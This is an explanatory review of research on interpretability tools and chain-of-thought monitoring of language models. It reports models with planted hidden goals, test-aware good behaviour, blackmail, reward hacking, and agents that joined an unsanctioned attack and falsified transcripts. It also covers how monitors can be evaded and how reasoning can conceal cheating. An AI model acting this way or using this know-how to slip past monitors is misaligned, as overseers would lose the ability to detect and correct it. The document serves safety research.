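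Researchers could test this last part of the curve on programs that play Go better than any person. If people could easily read such a program's concepts from its weights, concepts would not become alien as soon as a system passed human level, at least in a narrow task. If long study turned up nothing useful, the concepts might be too alien to learn, or might never have been crisp. Olah could only speculate about AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself the game, but he hoped that people could understand its concepts with effort. Filan wrote that players had learned a good deal from the moves that Go programs recommended, but he knew of nothing new that anyone had learned about the game by looking inside one. He couldn't tell whether this was because nobody had tried hard enough.

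Olah also accepted that his approach might not work on networks that were much larger, made plans or worked with language. But he pointed out that in 2013 many people had thought it was impossible to really understand vision networks, and he believed nobody had expected researchers to get as far as they had.

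## What researchers have found inside language models (2020–2026)

In 2020, Olah and his colleagues published *Zoom In*, a detailed account of how InceptionV1 recognises objects. They treated features as the network's basic units. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "curve" or "car window". They then looked for circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. One neuron responds to cars, and its strongest incoming weights come from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window neuron are positive at the top of the area the car neuron covers and negative at the bottom, and the weights from the wheel neuron are the reverse. Anyone who reads these weights can see that the network detects a car by windows above wheels. Earlier work had mostly shown what a neuron responds to, but not how the network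 computes the response.

In the next layer, the network spread its representation of cars over several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. Olah's team suspected that this saved space in the network, since a car and a dog rarely occupy the same spot in a photograph. So even InceptionV1, which Olah had found easier to read than AlexNet, had neurons that matched no single concept.

### Five features in two neurons

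In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this kind of sharing, known as superposition, in tiny networks. They created the data themselves, so they knew which features it contained.

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to keep track of five features. Its state at any moment is a point on a plane, with one neuron's response along each axis. The network can give each feature its own direction on the plane, with the five directions spaced 360/5 = 72 degrees apart. It reads a feature by measuring how far the state extends in that feature's direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are

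its own direction: cos 0° = 1

each of its two neighbours: cos 72° ≈ 0.31

each of the other two: cos 144° ≈ −0.81

Units that set negative totals to zero, like those in the bank's network, remove the negative readings. The active feature still adds 0.31 of its strength to each neighbour's reading, but the network can cancel this by subtracting a small constant from every reading.

This fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network would therefore report feature 2 and miss the two active features. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the five are active together about 0.1% of the time. If each is active half the time, this happens 81% of the time. Accordingly, Elhage's networks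 used superposition when features were rare, but stored only the most important ones when features were common.

Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it responds fully to feature 1 and weakly to features 2 and 5, which may be unrelated. The neuron's responses would seem to have no clear meaning, although the network stores each feature in a definite direction. This also helps to explain the earlier dispute over random mixtures of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues could be right that meaning doesn't belong to single neurons even if Bau and colleagues are right that random mixtures are worse, because a random mixture would almost never point along a feature.

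### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. If features are directions among these numbers, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance what they are. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network:

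1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation x at one layer.
2. For each of n possible features, the autoencoder computes a strength, f_i = max(0, w_i·x + b_i). It has many more possible features than there are numbers in x.
3. It rebuilds the activation from the features' directions: x̂ = f_1·d_1 + … + f_n·d_n.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make |x − x̂|² + λ·(f_1 + … + f_n) as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second charges a price λ for using features.
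5. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongest, give it a label, and test the label by turning the feature up or down inside the language model.

The penalty in step 4 separates the features. Suppose feature 2 in the two-neuron network is active at strength 1. The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly by using either feature 2 at strength 1 or features 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each, since they point to either side of feature 2. The penalty is 1 for the single feature and 3.24 for the pair, so training favours the single feature.

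Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Its largest autoencoder had about 34 million possible features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

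The inventory of features was far from complete. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active. The rebuilt activations left up to 35% of the variation in the originals unexplained, and the study covered only one layer. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an autoencoder's features against, but researchers can check whether the features help with a task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test that led them to change their research direction. In an earlier progress update, the team had named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

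The researchers wanted to detect from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different collections, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

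The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples, without listing the model's features. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. One using about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

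More troubling, a linear probe also did worse on new prompts when the researchers trained it on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the information the probe needed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* after comparing autoencoders with simpler methods on a range of probing tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative for comparison.

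These results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to watch for a known problem. They are weaker evidence against using them to find an unknown one, because a probe needs labelled examples, and nobody has examples of AGIs with and without hidden goals. Smith and colleagues did find the autoencoder useful for discovery. It showed them that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. They thought they could probably have found this in other ways, given more time. An autoencoder also can't reveal information that it discards, which limits its use for discovery.

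Smith and colleagues gave the method lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in it. They also doubted whether a model has a set of "true concepts". If it doesn't, Olah's hope that stronger networks will have clearer concepts may have no exact meaning.

### Following a model's steps

Even a perfect list of features would not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million features imitate the original's neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the others, removed the features that hardly mattered and grouped the rest by meaning. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

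In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model output "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had identified the state as a separate step. The graph also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model had used a shortcut as well.

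In another case, the model had to rhyme with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found planned words like these in about half the poems they studied.

Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. One reason is that the replacement model copies the way the original moves information between words, without explaining it, and corrects its remaining errors with terms that nobody can interpret. Without those corrections, the largest replacement model in the companion methods paper chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit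 Tracing*.

A replacement can also reach the right answer through steps the original model doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. The type of replacement Lindsey's team used turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, partly because the penalty on using many features favored this. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could therefore come from the method rather than from Claude. The evidence for the step through Texas is stronger, because changing that step in the original model changed the answer.

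The case most relevant to AI risk was a model with a hidden goal. Researchers had trained it to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. When they sampled 50 completions of an exchange about law schools, the model drifted into telling the user to vote in 56% of them and to call the emergency number 911 in another 42%. Suppressing the features that represented the flaws reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. To the researchers' surprise, those features were active in every conversation, even those where the flaws were irrelevant.

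METR's tests did not settle whether o3 cheated because of a general goal or because of habits that training had rewarded. An attribution graph can partly answer the same question for the model with the hidden goal. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", which was one of the answers its training had encouraged. Ordinary recipe features contributed most to this answer, which looks like habit. But suppressing the features that represent the reward model's flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", so the goal contributed too.

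In this case the researchers had trained the goal into the model and knew what it was. Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would quite likely miss an important computation in a model that nobody had prepared for them. They wrote that finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce suspicion that the model was dangerous.

### Networks trained to be readable

The methods described so far try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, this eventually left only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept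 over many neurons.

The networks learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers deleted as much of the network as they could while it still did the task. The circuits that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, or dense, networks of similar ability. One task was to close a piece of text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse network did this with nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and a later part of the network copied this second signal to the end of the text.

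Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that this should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. When they tested long lists, the network did fail, as did dense networks of similar ability. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to predict behaviour in cases they had not yet tried.

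But it covers very little. The researchers interpreted circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. The main parts of the bracket circuit also had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their account had another 1,217. The circuit explains what the network does on the test examples, but those connections may matter on other inputs.

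Sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense ones, so developers who insisted on this kind of transparency would fall behind. Gao and colleagues thought sparse networks would probably never match the most capable models. They hoped to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to use the circuits they found as a guide to what to look for in stronger models.

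They also trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network's activations, the dense network became much more likely to choose the other mark. They called these results preliminary. In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers could explain many of the remaining weights in sparse networks one at a time, which they could not do for dense networks.

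### Words a model has not yet written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside dense commercial models without trying to explain every connection. They asked which words a model's internal state made it likely to produce, either immediately or later. If h is the activation at some layer, a small change in h will affect the activation at the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

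J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying an activation by J estimates what it will contribute to the final layer. The model's last step then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list that people can read. Averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model output in general, rather than in one particular text. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes like J.

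When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 factual questions with one unstated step. The new answer ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

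A single swap could also change the answers to several kinds of question. After the researchers swapped France for China, Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

About 25 of these word directions were active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but much of the model's reasoning depended on them. Gurnee's team split the representation of each unstated step into the part that the word directions could express, which was about 10–15% of it, and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the word directions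 fixed. When they removed the ten strongest word directions at each token across most of the middle layers, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at questions with an unstated step.

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discussed the result in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee's team took no position on whether language models have experiences, and the lens's usefulness for reading a model doesn't depend on the answer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method also works outside Anthropic.

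The lens also gives testers something to try when they suspect that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that did not appear in the model's output. When the researchers removed the directions for those words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well.

But much of what a model does never passes through the workspace. Asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. When the researchers replaced Spanish with French in the workspace, it named Victor Hugo. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish with or without the swap. Gurnee and colleagues warned that training might make a harmful behaviour automatic in the same way, so that the lens would miss it. They did not claim that monitoring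 the workspace would be enough to catch a dangerous plan.

### Did stronger networks become easier to read?

Olah had expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because they would have room for complete concepts. Some of the evidence from language models fits this. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used more features that didn't depend on a particular language than a smaller, less capable model did. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, it became more capable and easier to interpret. The swaps of unstated steps also worked more often in Sonnet and Opus than in Haiku.

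Each of these comparisons has a weakness. A feature that works in many languages is more abstract, but it is not necessarily easier for researchers to see what the model does with it. Gao's networks were tiny, and the team had trouble getting beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. If each of the 50 questions about unstated steps was one trial, the gap between Haiku and the larger models comes to eight questions, and some of that gap could be chance. Sonnet and Opus did not differ. Gurnee and colleagues said they did not know how the workspace changes with a model's size.

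Olah's explanation also needs revising. A stronger network has more neurons, but it also learns more features. If most of those features are rare, superposition remains useful however many neurons the network has. Single neurons can therefore stay hard to read even if the features stored across them become clearer. The rise in his curve may hold for features, but people need tools to find them, and those tools have so far missed a great deal.

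The circuits as a whole did not get simpler. Lindsey and colleagues described the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers as their most consistent finding. Gao and colleagues thought more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". No one has properly tested the curve, which would require using the same measure of readability on a series of dense language models from weak to strong.

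These methods are poorly suited to testing the last part of the curve, where concepts become alien. The Jacobian lens can describe a concept only with tokens from the model's vocabulary, most of which people also know. Gurnee's team sometimes got lists of words that made no sense to them. An alien concept might produce such a list, but the team could not tell whether the lists were noise, concepts with no one-word name, or real content they had failed to recognise.

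### Whether interpretability can arrive in time

Some critics thought researchers should stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In a May 2025 article, cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the project a "misguided quest". They compared AI models to other complex systems, such as brains, whose behaviour people have rarely managed to explain by starting from the smallest parts. They preferred to study broad patterns of activity. Linear probes, one example of this approach, detected harmful requests better than autoencoders did, but using them requires knowing what to look for.

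*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* makes the more moderate argument that looking inside a model is a useful safeguard alongside others, such as traps designed to get a model to reveal its intentions. In this view, neither inspection nor testing is very reliable alone, and it is a mistake to treat interpretability as the one dependable way to catch deception. Smith and colleagues similarly thought that an imperfect understanding of a model's computation might be enough to detect deception.

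Amodei was more hopeful. In 2013 he had told Yudkowsky that it should not be too hard to examine what an AI was computing. By 2025 he was the chief executive of Anthropic, and his essay *The urgency of interpretability* (2025) argued that researchers could develop something like an MRI scan for AI, but that AI was advancing faster than the tools for understanding it. He imagined developers scanning a model for problems such as power-seeking, training it further to treat them and then scanning it again, as a doctor might with a patient (quoted in EDRM, *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI*, 2025).

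Part of his evidence came from an exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model and others tried to find it. Some succeeded, especially with the help of interpretability tools, as ZME Science reported in *We Don't Know How AI Works*. Anthropic then aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

This goal is closer to the critics' position than it may seem, because developers could detect most problems without explaining the whole network. The dispute is mainly about reliability and time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, Amodei projected in 2025 that reliably understanding models' internals could take 5 to 10 years. The same article cites a forecast of human-level AI as early as 2027. Amodei wanted to narrow the gap with more research and with export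 controls on the technology that rival countries would need. He thought the controls could allow more time for safety work.

The results of 2025 and 2026 make detecting most problems a more plausible goal than it was when researchers could only label neurons. They give less reason to expect that researchers will reliably detect deception. Anthropic's planted flaws stayed where the first team put them, but a deceptive system of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues described might hide its goals from inspectors, so a scan that found most problems could still miss its deception.

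## Reasoning written in words as a source of transparency (2022–2026)

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to try to interpret the numbers inside a language model. Language models also produce evidence in ordinary words. If a user asks a model to work through a problem step by step, it writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. People can read this text, although the weights that produced it remain as obscure as before.

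Researchers discovered in 2021 and 2022 that prompting models to think out loud made them more capable (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). Companies then used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which think at length before answering. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores each result, and the training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The grader normally scores only the answer, so the model has no direct incentive to write reasoning that looks good.

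A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before its answer and takes that text as input as it continues, so the text can be part of the computation that produces the answer. By contrast, an explanation that a person gives after making a choice plays no part in the choice. In 2017, Dewey hoped for systems that reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of. People can usually read the steps a reasoning model writes, but the model doesn't need their approval to use those steps.

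### When the text has to carry the reasoning

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can return from a later layer to an earlier one only if the model writes a token and then reads it as new input.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. (Real layers don't divide up so neatly.) Without writing anything down, the model can do at most 100 steps. A calculation of 1,000 steps needs at least ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write intermediate results in its text at least nine times.

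The text is also a narrow channel. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits

from the last layer back to the first, whereas an activation contains thousands of numbers.

This argument implies that some of the reasoning is in the text, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues thought that current models mostly don't, because they learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experimental support for the first part of the argument, from tasks too hard for the model to do without a chain of thought.

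On easier tasks, a model can reason without writing the steps down. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, worked out that Dallas is in Texas without writing "Texas". Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. An AI planning to copy itself to another computer unnoticed would probably need a long chain of reasoning, at least some of it written, but an AI with permission to delete a company's records could do it in one step. As people trust AI systems with more important tasks, more of the possible harms will be ones that don't require long reasoning.

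### Do models write their real reasons?

A chain of thought is faithful if its steps match the ones that produced the answer. Comparing them directly requires understanding the network, so researchers look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior.

In one common test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that the answer is C. If the model picks A without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes an early result of this kind by Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that language models took answers from superficial cues in the prompt and then wrote reasoning that rationalised them, much as the shoppers who chose stockings by position had done.

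Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 40 questions, and the model mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. Anyone who relied on its written reasoning would be misled about the other 30. But the test doesn't show that the model meant to conceal anything, and it provides little evidence about harder tasks. A model that can answer a simple question without written reasoning doesn't need to mention the hint, but if it needs notes to finish a harder task, it has to put something useful in them. Korbak and colleagues made this criticism of faithfulness tests in general, including those in Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Such tests typically use simple questions and don't separate a model's need to reason in writing from its tendency to do so.

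In 2023, Lanham and colleagues changed models' reasoning instead of the question. They cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the right answer. This suggests that the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning, although a model might have noticed a mistake and corrected it without comment.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a cue in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in contradictory answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, at least one answer must be wrong. If it also supports each answer with a different line of argument, it has probably fitted the arguments to the answers.

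Reasoning models are more faithful than models without reasoning training, but they are still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these tests, mentions a comparison that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. However, that comparison used only one type of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

### What a monitor can use

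A safety monitor is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. It doesn't need a complete account of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A rambling chain of thought that leaves out most of the computation is still monitorable if it mentions a plan to cheat, and it is much more useful to a monitor than an accurate derivation that doesn't mention that the model had already seen the answer.

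*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes easy-to-run measures of two aspects of monitorability: legibility, or whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning the text includes. Any capable language model can do the scoring. But scores based only on the text can't establish whether the model being scored used that reasoning.

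Korbak and colleagues called monitoring an opportunity because it had already worked. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks often wrote something like "Let's hack" first. Models that pretended to have good goals often revealed this in their reasoning. The reasoning also showed when a model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers could compare how often Claude resorted to blackmail when it thought a situation was real and when it thought it was a test only because Claude had written down which it thought it was.

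This candour arises partly because the chain of thought, much like the network's internal activations, is not graded during training. A model that would lose reward for stating bad intentions in its answer may therefore still state them in its reasoning.

The paper had unusually broad support. Its co-authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several safety organisations. They included Hubinger, who had warned about hidden learned goals, and Hendrycks, who wanted researchers to give up reverse-engineering whole networks. Hinton endorsed it, although he had argued in 2018 against making AI systems explain themselves. These positions are compatible, because monitoring means reading what the model writes while it works, without asking it to justify itself.

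### Reading the agents' reasoning after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts with their raw chains of thought.

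The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, though someone who saw only the attack could easily have assumed they were stealing the test answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

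This is much more than people could have learned from the weights in the same time. But, like METR's tests of o3, it leaves open whether the cheating came from a goal or from habit.

The text was also difficult to analyze because there was so much of it. The investigators handed much of the work to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigators were also unsure what some passages meant. They first took the recurring word "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could redact confidential material and limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, but METR reported that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

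The readable reasoning explained the attack afterwards but didn't prevent it. OpenAI later extended its monitoring to all tool use by its new model, GPT-6 Astra, including during testing and training.

### Why the opportunity might not last

Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile because it may depend on how companies happened to train their models in 2025. One danger was that companies would use more reinforcement learning. If only the final answer earns a reward, nothing keeps the reasoning in good English, and language models had drifted away from it in earlier experiments.

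Grading a model's reasoning could make that reasoning less transparent. If a grader lowers the score whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating, the model can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the grader can't tell which has happened.

Developers could also create this pressure unintentionally. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may affect the reasoning too. Or a company might read the reasoning to find flaws in its training tasks, fix those flaws and train again. After several rounds, it could end up selecting training runs whose reasoning reveals less.

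New architectures could remove the need for written reasoning. If the network with 100 layers could run through them ten times before writing each token, it could do the 1,000-step calculation without writing down any intermediate steps.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They thought grading the reasoning steps might still be worthwhile if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

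### GPT-6 Astra

Early measurements were encouraging. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI reported that models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. A smaller model that thought for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation. OpenAI later released much of its test suite and added results for older models, including o3, to their system cards, which describe its safety tests.

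Astra, released in September 2026, did worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In each test, Astra did a task and a monitor answered a question about what it had done. OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure that, in its simplest form, is

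(share of real cases it detects) × (share of other cases it clears).

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Only the chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Only the actions and final answers | Higher |
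| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, it was usually about as easy to monitor, but there were exceptions. In a test involving patients' opinions on health questions, the opinions shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of them. Its final answers acknowledged the opinions more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better. On coding tasks that could not be done honestly, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup.

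Astra could also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it could manage this way might have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take people. In one example, a user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. The question required memory rather than long reasoning, so the example doesn't contradict the argument from layers. But as models do more inside a single pass, they will need to write down their reasoning for fewer dangerous tasks.

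Astra also had more control over its written reasoning than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about their style or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to, although apparently not on tasks that required written reasoning.

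Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, so the reassuring result from the previous year may not hold for newer training runs. OpenAI had not established the cause, but it was fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought was not responsible. Astra reportedly used a looped architecture, which runs some layers repeatedly, but OpenAI was quite confident that this didn't explain the increase. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

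OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it behaved better. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks set by OpenAI's employees, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. But if Astra is harder to monitor, some of that difference could come from actions by Astra that the monitor missed. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding every task where either model's written reasoning showed this awareness made little difference to the result, but it couldn't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test and didn't write it down. OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

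### Attempts to keep reasoning readable

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, including that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Companies can break this guideline by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders had seen chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the company's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the analysis.

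By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described checks of monitorability during training as well as before release. OpenAI also agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, will test several claims, including that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert the company's safeguards. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence from their reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Another company, Goodfire, will study the models' internals, which could help where the written reasoning is missing or misleading.

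In a later proposal, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that developers wanting to cross the first limit would have to meet criteria centred on monitorability, because OpenAI had found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more capable by thinking for longer without appearing closer to the limit.
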